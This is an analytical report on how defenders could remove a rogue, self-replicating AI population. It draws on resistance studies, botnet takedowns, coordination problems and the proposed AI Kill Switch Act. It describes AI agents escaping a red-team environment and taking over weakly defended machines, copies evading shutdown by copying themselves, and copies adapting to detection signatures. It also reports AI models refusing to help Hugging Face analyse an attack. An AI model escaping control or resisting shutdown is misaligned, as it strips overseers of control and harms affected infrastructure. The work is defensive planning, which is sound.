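Farmers can spray two insecticides as a mixture, rotate them on a fixed schedule, or use one until it fails and then switch. The REX Consortium, a group of French researchers, reviewed 29 modelling papers and 17 experiments that compared such strategies for pesticides and drugs. Each row below gives the results for the first strategy against the second:

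| Comparison | Models | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture against rotation | 14 wins, 1 loss, 1 that depended on the settings | 2 wins, 5 ties, 1 loss |
| Mixture against switching after failure | 11 wins, 3 that depended on the settings | 8 wins, 2 ties |
| Rotation against switching after failure | 3 wins, 4 ties | 7 wins, 2 ties |

Defenders without a plan would probably wait for one measure to fail before trying another. In these comparisons, that approach never performed best, except possibly under some model settings.

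The experiments favor mixtures over rotations much less strongly than the models do. The REX Consortium suggests that many experiments were too short to show a difference between the two. In most of them, resistance appeared when researchers used one product alone, but not during either a mixture or a rotation. All but one also began with more than one individual per thousand resistant to at least one product, which reduces the advantage of a mixture. The models may be the better guide for insecticides that are new to a pest. But more than one AI copy per thousand could easily be protected against at least one countermeasure, so in this respect the experiments may be closer to what defenders would face.

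A mixture can also work less well than a rotation when resistance makes insects much less able to survive or reproduce. Under a rotation, insects that resist one product are at a disadvantage while farmers are using the other, and their numbers may fall. A mixture has no such periods. Among AI copies, this would matter mainly for those whose protection, such as spare accounts, uses a lot of resources.

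In the models, one condition that helps mixtures is leaving some insects untreated, which slows resistance because they mate with resistant insects and dilute the trait. Sparing some copies of a rogue AI would only leave more copies, because the spared ones wouldn't dilute resistance in the rest.

*Comparing treatment strategies to reduce antibiotic resistance* reports a clearer result from a laboratory experiment that imitated the spread of bacterial infection between patients. Combining the drugs worked better than every other strategy as long as no bacteria resistant to both drugs entered from outside. The advantage did not appear to come from using more antibiotic in total. When doubly resistant bacteria did enter, every strategy failed. Using two countermeasures at once is therefore a good way to keep copies of an AI from developing protection against both, but it works poorly against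 copies that already have that protection.

### When partial protection favours a sequence

Dabi and colleagues compared both approaches in simulated tumours. When no single mutation protected against both drugs, giving the drugs together worked better than switching from one to the other, even with perfect timing. Each drug in the sequence killed 90% of the cells it could affect in every cycle of cell division. The combination worked better even when each of its drugs killed only 45%, or about 70% together.

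The researchers then made one in ten resistance mutations give partial protection against both drugs. They compared a combination in which each drug killed 40% with a sequence in which each killed 80%, to keep the total dose the same. The sequence did better when the shared protection was stronger than 0.4, on a scale where 1 is complete protection. At 0.5, the sequence eradicated the tumour in 63% of simulations, compared with 10% for the combination.

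Under the model's survival formula, a cell with shared protection of 0.5 leaves an average of 1.02 cells per cycle under the combination and 0.96 under a single drug at 80%. The difference is small, but it means that cells of this type slowly multiply under the combination and slowly die out under the single drug. If the first drug continues for long enough, it can remove many of the cells that might have survived the second.

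The sequence has this advantage only because the combination uses half-strength drugs. If a patient could take both drugs at 80% together, the same cell would leave only 0.58 cells per cycle. Defenders who can use all their measures at full strength therefore have little reason to prefer a sequence on these grounds. When the shared protection was nearly complete, both approaches usually failed.

The result also depends on how the model represents shared protection. Dabi and colleagues reported in a January 2025 preprint that the sequence did better at every strength of protection. In the published version, which uses a different formula, the sequence does better only when shared protection is above 0.4 and resistance mutations are common enough.

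Further simulations varied the relative strengths of the two drugs in a combination. Equal strengths worked best, even when cells became resistant to one drug far more often than to the other. If one drug is much stronger, the weaker one does little to stop cells that resist the stronger one. Similarly, adding a few token network blocks to a thorough round of account closures would do little to stop copies that could survive the closures.

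### Full doses in breast cancer

Trials in patients also suggest that the choice can depend on how much of each drug people can tolerate. *Increasing the dose intensity of chemotherapy by more frequent administration* (Gray, Bradley and colleagues, 2019) combined six trials, with 11,028 women in total, that compared giving two types of chemotherapy in sequence with giving them together. Over ten years, the cancer returned in 28.1% of women given the drugs in sequence and 31.3% of those given them together.

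Doctors could give higher doses of each drug when they gave the drugs one at a time. In the five trials that tested the schedule without changing any other drugs, the average weekly doses were 23% and 32% higher when the drugs were given in sequence. The higher doses may explain most of the benefit. *Progress in adjuvant chemotherapy for breast cancer* describes a trial of 2,005 patients that found no difference between the two schedules after three years, although giving treatment every two weeks instead of every three did help.

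An older trial, reported in *Sequential or alternating doxorubicin and CMF regimens in breast cancer* (Bonadonna et al., 1995), compared a sequence with rapid alternation. It included 403 women who had had surgery for breast cancer that had spread to more than three lymph nodes. One group received four courses of doxorubicin, then eight of CMF, a mixture of three other drugs. The other received one course of doxorubicin after every two of CMF. Both groups had 12 courses, three weeks apart.

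After ten years, 58% of the women in the sequential group were alive, compared with 44% in the alternating group. The figures for survival without a relapse were 42% and 28%. Part of the difference may be because the alternating group was more ill at the start, as 38% of them had cancer in more than ten lymph nodes, compared with 29% of the sequential group.

According to Oncology News International's *Sequential Chemotherapy Proves Better Than Alternating Regimen in Node-Positive Breast Cancer*, Bonadonna gave several possible reasons for the result, including the intensity of the doxorubicin treatment, the use of full doses and the lack of cross-resistance between doxorubicin and CMF. The sequential group had its four courses of doxorubicin within about nine weeks, while the alternating group waited nine weeks between doxorubicin courses.

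Alternating treatments also did worse in some groups of patients in a trial by Chacon, Romero Acuña and colleagues (1997), *Less efficacy with alternating regimen as adjuvant chemotherapy*. These trials suggest that defenders who have to use measures separately should apply each one thoroughly before switching, but they don't show whether a sequence is better than simultaneous treatment.

### Three botnet operations

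Defenders have tried striking several parts of a botnet at once, with mixed results. GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, had infected between 500,000 and one million computers, according to the law firm Hunton. It also installed CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted victims' files for ransom.

The machines in the GameOver Zeus botnet passed instructions to one another, so there was no central server to seize. If they lost contact, they could look for new instructions at a changing list of domain names. Disrupting the peer-to-peer network would have sent the machines to those domains unless they were blocked too. Blocking only the domains would have left the network running, as happened with Conficker.

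On 30 May 2014, after months of preparation, defenders began to attack both. CrowdStrike, which took part, says in *GameOver* (2014) that the operation also disrupted CryptoLocker. Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks infected computers, describes machines in many countries contacting defenders' servers after the authorities seized the backup names. According to Virus Bulletin (2014), the Danish firm Heimdal Security reported that new CryptoLocker infections had fallen from 8,000 a day to almost zero. Two experts involved in the operation discussed the planning with Krebs on Security (2014) but were reluctant to reveal the weaknesses they had used.

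The US Department of Justice alleged that a man named Bogachev helped run both GameOver Zeus and CryptoLocker, but authorities did not arrest him. In July, about six weeks after the operation, researchers found a new version of GameOver Zeus that no longer used the peer-to-peer network. It remained much smaller than the original.

The TrickBot malware gave ransomware gangs access to victims' computers, and a 2020 operation against it concentrated on its control servers. Microsoft reported that it and its partners had disabled 62 of the 69 servers they first identified. TrickBot's operators tried to add 59 more, and the defenders disabled all but one of those. TrickBot still kept operating into 2021.

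In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers behind Emotet, another botnet that installed malware for other criminals. Ukrainian police also arrested two suspects. In April the police used the servers they controlled to send infected machines an update that removed Emotet. It returned in November, when machines infected with TrickBot began installing a new version.

| Operation | What defenders struck together | What remained | Time to recovery |
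|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Peer-to-peer network, backup domain names and CryptoLocker | Infected machines and the alleged administrator | New version in about six weeks, but much smaller |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Control servers | Operators, infected machines and a few servers | Replacement servers within days |
| Emotet, 2021 | Control servers and two suspects, followed by a clean-up | Other members of the group, and TrickBot | Nearly ten months |

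Recovery was quickest after the operation that left the most in place and slowest after the one that added arrests and a clean-up. But three cases can't show how much striking all at once contributed. The arrests may have delayed Emotet more than the loss of its servers did, and operators sometimes abandon one botnet because they prefer another. The recovery times also measure different things, since releasing a new version is not the same as returning to full size.

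Human operators rebuilt all three botnets. A rogue AI population might have no operators apart from the copies themselves, so removing every copy could end it. But if the copies could write their own replacement tools, they might recover faster than a criminal group that has to hire programmers. The clearest lesson is that a simultaneous strike on one AI population could fail if another population kept copies of its software. Emotet came back through another botnet, which defenders had struck three months before they struck Emotet.

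### When defenders can't do everything at once

Harm to legitimate users is the main practical limit on simultaneous action. Suppose each of three measures, at full strength, removes 90% of copies but wrongly cuts off 1% of a cloud company's customers. A milder version of each removes 70% of copies and cuts off 0.5% of customers. If the company can cut off at most 1.5% of customers at once, it can use all three mild versions together but not all three at full strength.

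The three mild measures leave 270 of 10,000 copies if their effects are independent. The company could instead use the measures one after another at full strength, restoring innocent customers' accounts after each strike. Even if the survivors doubled between strikes, only 40 copies would remain. The sequence would lose its advantage if the survivors adapted enough that the second and third measures each removed less than about 74% of them.

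As in the breast cancer trials, the choice depends partly on how much harm each increase in strength causes. Narrower measures can make simultaneous action possible. A defender might use address blocks as blunt as Italy's Piracy Shield only after more precise measures have failed. A company closing accounts could put hospitals and emergency services on a list for human review.

Speed is another limit, because a cloud company can close accounts in minutes but a court order may take weeks. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and their number doubles every week. Defenders can use measure A now but need three weeks to prepare measure B, and each measure leaves 10% of the copies it is used against. If they wait and use both together, they face 8,000 copies and leave 80. If they use A immediately, 100 copies remain and grow to 800 before B reduces them to 80.

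The final number is the same, but acting immediately leaves far fewer copies at large during those three weeks. However, the survivors may use the time to prepare. If this means 30% of them survive B instead of 10%, 240 copies remain. Defenders would have to decide whether preventing three weeks of harm was worth leaving 160 more copies at the end. If the copies were attacking hospitals, it probably would be.

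Some measures can't start until another has worked. The police could send the removal update to machines infected with Emotet only because they already controlled its servers. Seizing GameOver Zeus's backup domain names made infected machines contact defenders, who could then locate those machines. In an AI outbreak, a clean-up might similarly depend on records from accounts that had already been closed.

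Measures can also interfere with each other. The REX Consortium lists this as one obstacle to mixing drugs or pesticides, since one product can weaken another. A network block could stop the large file transfers that a detection signature matches, and closing an account too early could prevent investigators from tracing its payments. Defenders would need to copy the records first or delay the measure that would destroy the evidence.

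### Combining the two approaches

Defenders can use several measures at once and then switch to a different combination, as doctors already do when treating childhood leukaemia. The REX Consortium suggests doing this with pests, so that those that survive one mixture meet another. Dabi and colleagues likewise point out that each of the two "drugs" in their model could itself be a combination.

Against a rogue population, the measures could be divided like this:

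| When | Measures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Customer checks at cloud companies | They slow the search for replacement accounts |
| First strike | Account termination, freezes on known funds, and a clean-up using one detection signature | They reach copies on both rented and hijacked machines, and make it harder to pay for new accounts |
| In reserve | A second signature that matches an unrelated feature | Survivors have had no chance to learn what it matches |
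| Only if needed | Broad network blocks and power cuts | They cause the most harm to other users |

The first strike should continue while defenders prepare the next.

The case for the reserve depends on how quickly signatures stop working. Suppose defenders have two unrelated signatures, each able to remove 90% of copies on compromised machines. These machines hold 1,900 copies at the start, and another 720 arrive after account closures. Using both signatures immediately leaves only 19 of the original copies. But if the new arrivals have learned what both signatures match, all 720 survive, for a total of 739.

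If defenders hold one signature back, the first leaves 190 of the original copies, and the 720 arrivals bring the total to 910. The second signature, which is new to all of them, then reduces this to 91. Even if the 910 copies doubled before defenders used the second signature, only 182 would remain.

If using a signature revealed nothing, both plans would leave about 26 copies on compromised machines, as long as the copies didn't multiply in the meantime. Holding one signature back would then only add delay. Holding a measure back is therefore most useful when copies can defeat it as soon as they understand it.

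## Who could coordinate a sequence

A first strike that combined account closures, financial freezes and a clean-up would need at least a cloud company, a bank or exchange, and a security firm to act at about the same time. None of them can give orders to the others, and each has its own customers to protect.

### Who holds each measure

The speeds in this table are estimates, based partly on the earlier cases of account closures, bank complaints and botnet takedowns.

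| Actor | What it can do | Legal basis | Likely speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Stop their own models and cancel access keys | Ownership, terms of service | Minutes | Models on servers they control |
| Cloud and data-centre operators | Close accounts, stop machines, refuse customers | Customer contracts | Minutes, once they decide | Their own facilities |
| Banks and payment networks | Freeze accounts and refuse payments | Contracts, sanctions and money-laundering law, court orders | Hours to weeks | Their own customers and members |
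| Exchanges and token issuers | Freeze coins they hold or tokens they issue | Contracts, sanctions law, court orders | Minutes to days | Not bitcoin whose owner holds the key |
| Domain registries and internet providers | Block names and addresses | Contracts, orders from courts or regulators | Minutes to days | Names they manage and traffic they carry |
| Security firms | Write signatures and clean machines | The machine owner's consent | Hours to weeks | Their customers' machines |
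| Police | Seize servers, make arrests, sometimes remove malware remotely | Warrants | Weeks to months | Their own country and its partners |
| Courts | Order others to act | Statute | Hours to weeks | Their own jurisdiction |
| Cyber agencies | Warn and advise companies, and give orders to some government bodies | Statute | Hours | Mostly advisory outside government |

The organizations that can act fastest tend to have the least reach. An AI developer can stop a model on its own servers within minutes, but it can't switch off a copy running on a hijacked machine. A cloud company can close a copy's account but can't freeze the money that would pay for another account. A security firm may know how to find copies on a hospital's server, but under American computer crime law it generally needs permission to go in and remove them.

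Police and courts can override a refusal, but they work slowly and mostly within their own borders. Since 2016, American judges have been able to issue a single warrant covering hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, which makes a nationwide clean-up possible. Such a warrant gives the police no authority over machines in other countries.

Even an organisation that deploys agents on purpose loses control of them as they spread. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In each successive setting, other parties hold more of the useful controls. The study assumes that some organisation still governs at least one of the agents,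 which would not be true of a rogue population.

### When one company moves first

Suppose 10,000 copies are spread evenly across ten cloud companies and double every week. The companies need a week to prepare account closures that will remove 90% of the copies. If they wait and act together, there will be 20,000 copies by then and 2,000 will survive.

Now suppose one company is ready today and acts alone. It removes 900 of the 1,000 copies on its servers, leaving 9,100 across the ten companies. A week later there are 18,200, and the survivors have learned what the first closures matched. If the joint closures now remove only half of them, 9,100 are left. In this example, acting early leaves more copies than waiting if it lowers the later success rate from 90% to below 89%.

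The company that moved first would still have protected its own customers, which its managers could reasonably say was their job. During that week it would have had 100 to 200 copies on its servers instead of 1,000 to 2,000. If each of the ten companies had an independent 5% chance per week of acting early, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40% in the first week and nearly 80% within three weeks.

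A company might also reveal a campaign without anyone deciding to. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures make sense for agents inside the company's own systems, but copies elsewhere could treat an automatic shutdown as a warning.

Asking everyone to wait is therefore a weak solution. A better one is for the companies to prepare before an outbreak and agree that if one has to strike, the rest will strike the same day. In the example, if all ten could act today, before the copies learned anything, only 1,000 would remain. Companies that weren't ready could still take quieter steps, such as recording matches, tightening checks on new customers and moving hospitals' data off affected machines.

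The agreement would also need a deadline and a list of members the strike could proceed without. If five organisations each have an independent 90% chance of being ready on the agreed day, there is only about a 59% chance that all five will be ready.

### Legal obstacles

A company that finds rogue copies and waits may later have to explain the delay to customers harmed in the meantime. The law may also prevent it from keeping the discovery secret. Companies listed on American stock exchanges generally have four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material, although the Attorney General can delay this to protect national security or public safety. In the European Union, hosting companies generally have to give customers specific reasons for suspending their accounts, and a truthful reason could reveal what a detection signature matches.

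A cloud company's terms usually let it suspend a customer on suspicion, but a wrongly suspended business might sue or leave. That risk could make companies hesitate to suspend anyone without an order from a court or government.

Competition law treats sharing information differently from agreeing to refuse a customer. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange technical details of threats, but it expressly does not permit boycotts. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily, so companies can't assume that even this protection will last. A safer arrangement would give every company the same evidence and let each decide independently which accounts to close.

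The evidence also has to satisfy judges, who will want sworn statements about particular accounts or machines, and prosecutors, who will want the records intact. An AI agent can't be a defendant, but a court can still give orders to the registries and hosting companies that serve it. Microsoft has used this approach against botnets by suing unnamed operators and asking American courts to keep the case sealed until the seizure. Sealing the case helps keep a strike secret, but an American restraining order granted without notice normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, and some strikes would have to last longer.

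Some governments will not help at all, and the owners of Garantex knew this when they prepared its successor. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, keep contacts on call 24 hours a day to preserve evidence for one another, but Russia and China have not joined. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may leave no records and that even cooperative states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. He thinks a few uncooperative states might give way to diplomatic or economic pressure, but enough untracked hardware in such states would make control infeasible. Defenders could then do little more than block traffic from outside.

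### The Conficker Working Group

The coalition that blocked the Conficker worm's domain names in 2009 had no legal powers of its own. Its early members included Microsoft, Symantec, F-Secure, AOL, the Shadowserver Foundation and researchers at Georgia Tech. The registries VeriSign, Neustar, Afilias and China's CNNIC also took part, along with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. Each member used the powers it already had. Registries blocked names, researchers worked out which names the worm would generate next, and security firms ran sinkholes and wrote removal tools.

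This made the group quick to start. It needed no treaty or new law, and it brought in a Chinese registry alongside American companies.

The group kept the worm's authors from controlling most of the botnet, but it never cleaned up the infected machines, which its members saw as its main failure. Nobody in the group was responsible for the clean-up. The group could keep registries working on one countermeasure, but it had no comparable influence over the internet providers and machine owners who would have had to carry out the next.

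In a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, the Rendon Group drew other lessons from interviews with members. Trust among members made the group work, but it was hard to preserve as membership grew. Volunteers with other jobs did much of the work. Members also complained that the US government had contributed little. In a review for ICANN, Piscitello similarly concluded that a response improvised through personal contacts would be hard to sustain, and called for more permanent channels.

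In 2009, ICANN created an expedited process through which a registry facing a security threat can ask for a waiver of the contract terms that limit what it may do with domain names. Arranging similar permissions for cloud companies and banks in advance would save days in an AI outbreak.

### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame is a series of police actions against the malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access to victims' computers. France, Germany and the Netherlands led the first phase in May 2024, and Denmark, the United Kingdom and the United States took part. Police in Armenia, Bulgaria, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania, Switzerland and Ukraine supported it. Europol, the European Union's police agency, hosted the command post, and Eurojust, another EU agency, helped prosecutors in different countries work together. The results below are as reported by Europol.

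| Phase | Main targets | Results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee and TrickBot | Four arrests, 16 searches, over 100 servers and over 2,000 domain names |
| April 2025 | Customers of the SmokeLoader botnet | Arrests, house searches and interviews |
| May 2025 | Seven kinds of malware, including Bumblebee, DanaBot and QakBot | About 300 servers, 650 domain names, 20 arrest warrants and €3.5 million in cryptocurrency |
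| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and Elysium | One arrest, 11 searches, 1,025 servers and 20 domain names |

The April 2025 phase depended on evidence from the first one. In May 2024, police seized a database of customers who paid to install their own malware through SmokeLoader, and investigators spent the following months linking usernames to real people. The customers could not undo the seizure by moving to a new server.

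The operation also returned to targets that recovered. Security researchers saw Bumblebee again in October 2024, about five months after the first phase, and police struck it again in May 2025. DanaBot reappeared in November 2025, about six months after police disrupted it. Europol's totals count what police removed, so they don't show how much crime the operation prevented or whether the survivors of one phase were better able to withstand the next.

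Unlike the Conficker group, Endgame had courts that could compel companies to act, police who could make arrests, and an organisation that kept the campaign going after the first success. But its main phases were six months to a year apart, and copies of an AI might replicate within an hour. Police could use Endgame as a model for agreeing on jurisdiction and evidence, but they would probably have no time to make those agreements after a rogue AI population appeared.

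Police also publicised Endgame heavily, with videos that taunted suspects and hinted at further action. Such publicity may make criminals distrust one another, but copies of an AI might take it as a warning to prepare.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The leading American proposal for an emergency power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require certain companies to be able to stop their AI model, cut off users and shut the system down. A company would be covered if it offers others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

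If the Secretary of Homeland Security decided that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model obtaining its own weights without authorisation, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day. The company would carry out the order itself, because officials would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

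This would strengthen one measure but would not create a sequence. The order goes to the company responsible for the AI system, so it could not make a bank freeze an account, an internet provider block an address or the owner of a hijacked machine clean it up. If a population runs a leaked or openly released model, there might be no company that could stop it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises a related objection, that models may try to escape a shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere.

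Two details could even help a rogue population. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is far too long if copies can replicate within an hour. After receiving an order, the company would also have to notify the system's users "to the extent practicable", and a copy using a stolen key might read that notice. Congress could fix the second problem by allowing a short delay when notice would compromise another strike.

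It is also unclear whether the bill would cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes red-teaming and other structured tests, and that the break-in began during one. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a court might decide that the exclusion ended when the agents left that environment.

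On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump threatened before the election to veto Democratic bills, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). The Senate blocked a different shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, in September.

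Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate is misplaced because AI systems can't yet take over computers and resist being shut down. No known population has done both, but the agents in the Palisade tests did take over weakly defended machines. If a population outside the laboratory ever did the same, the bill would be of limited use, since it works mainly on systems that a company still controls. Gates would rather require monitoring, which would be useful whether or not that happened.

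The Stop Rogue AI Act, another bipartisan proposal, comes closer to monitoring. Giella reports that it would have the government's standards institute develop ways to track agents, verify who built and operates them, and revoke their access. Those standards could help a cloud company distinguish a customer's agent from a rogue copy, unless the copy had stolen the customer's credentials.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the AI institutes

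On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", named after the president's preferred term for AI. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes the force as a coordinating body, not a regulator, and says it should report within 120 days, which would be by early February 2027. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in technology, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

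Clayton's job already gives him access to intelligence that companies lack. One of the other three leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law and could tell companies what they may share. But none of the leaders Trump named is from Homeland Security, the Treasury or the Justice Department, which would have to issue shutdown orders under Lieu's bill, impose sanctions and obtain warrants, respectively.

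The force is developing ways for companies to report break-ins and other incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Reporting currently depends largely on the companies' goodwill, because neither federal law nor the accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents. Congress has made a smaller start with a new AI caucus, which would have no power to stop anything. More than two dozen House members have joined the caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures quickly and advise Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

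Government AI institutes can test models but can't order a shutdown. Delo puts the annual budget of the main American institute at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In an outbreak, the institutes might help most by identifying the model and predicting which countermeasures its copies could survive.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could help prevent misunderstandings even if neither country took part in a joint strike. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and it might mistake the closure of Chinese accounts on American clouds for another trade restriction. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the US Commerce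 Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November and that China objected.

Days before Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, an investor told AFP that it was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end of the channel (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, and the two leaders agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. Neither government appears to have published working rules for the channel since then.

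Delo describes Chinese oversight of AI as divided among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff, so even choosing who should answer a call may be difficult. In a modest early test, each side could send the other the fingerprint of a harmless file and measure how long the fingerprint took to reach a cloud company that could search for the file.

### Playbooks and exercises

Gruetzemacher cites three plans from 2025 for what to do after losing control of an AI, two by RAND researchers and one by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems. His own framework has three classes of response. Against an AI that deliberately resists, the first consists of monitoring, isolation and defensive AI tools. The second adds network shutdowns and compute denial, and the third extends to power and other critical infrastructure. Like Vermeer's sketch, his framework orders measures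 by severity, not by what the surviving copies can withstand.

Gruetzemacher wants automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidents, such as several companies' agents driving one another out of control, and deliberate, authorised steps for a hostile AI. That division may be too strict given how fast copies can replicate. Officials could authorise some narrow measures against a hostile AI in advance, such as closing accounts that match two independent signatures, while leaving power cuts to a deliberate decision. Gruetzemacher also warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts defenders back where they started.

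CISA, the American cyber agency, held two exercises with companies in 2024 on security incidents involving AI, and published a playbook for sharing information in January 2025. There appears to be no public record of an exercise in which a cloud company, a bank, a registry and the police practised a sequence of countermeasures against copies that adapted after each one.

### Risks to lawful users

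Any power to remove rogue copies quickly could also cut off legitimate customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses could lose services they depend on if the government shut down a model. Lieu's bill would have officials consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure, which reduces the danger but leaves smaller customers at risk of losing service.

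Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent. After an incident, the bill would let the Secretary identify particular users for suspension, and the grounds include a risk that they will break the model's terms of service. A government could use this power against journalists or political opponents who had nothing to do with the incident, as long as it could present the order as proportionate.

The bill's safeguards mainly protect companies. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. A suspended user would have no equivalent right under the bill, and the company might not think one small customer worth a lawsuit. The order would also have no expiry date.

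Congress could limit these powers without slowing the first strike much. An order could lapse after two weeks unless a judge renewed it, and every suspended customer could receive an explanation once the strike was over. A person could review urgent appeals within hours. The department could publish how many accounts it had closed and how many closures were mistakes.

Companies could abuse a shared list of rogue agents, for example by getting a competitor's agents added to it. An independent auditor should therefore be able to see why each agent is listed. Some people worry that talk of rogue AI lets developers escape blame for poor security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*. A developer that ran the response to its own model's escape could have a reason to delete evidence.

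### Who should convene the others

A national cyber agency has the best access to other parts of government. It can receive classified intelligence, help police prepare warrants and speak to companies that compete with one another. But its authority stops at the border, and companies may hesitate to share early suspicions with an agency that could fine them. In the United States, Homeland Security would use the powers in Lieu's bill through CISA, which lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

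An industry body could act faster. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, already has an agreement for sharing information about threats, and its members control much of the world's rented computing. It could also settle practical problems in advance. The Los Angeles Times reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, leading American AI models refused to help because of their safety rules, and the company turned to a Chinese model. But the forum includes no banks or police, it can't compel outsiders, and its members would want to protect their reputations.

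International networks cover more territory. Europol has kept police from many countries working on one campaign for more than a year, but it depends on national authorities for warrants and arrests. Government AI institutes in several countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, have a network for joint testing. Their staff understand the technology better than most police do, but the network has no enforcement powers, and China is not a member.

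A national cyber agency in each country is probably the best choice. It would propose a date and share evidence but have no power to order a shutdown itself. Companies would act under their own contracts, and courts or ministers would order anything that companies could not lawfully do on their own authority. Europol or a similar network would align the dates across borders. Separating these roles would slow the response somewhat, but an official who wanted to misuse a shutdown would need other people's cooperation.

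The convener's orders would need as much protection from the copies as its plans do. A forged order could set off a strike too early or cut off the defenders' own accounts, so members would have to agree before an outbreak on how to verify orders.
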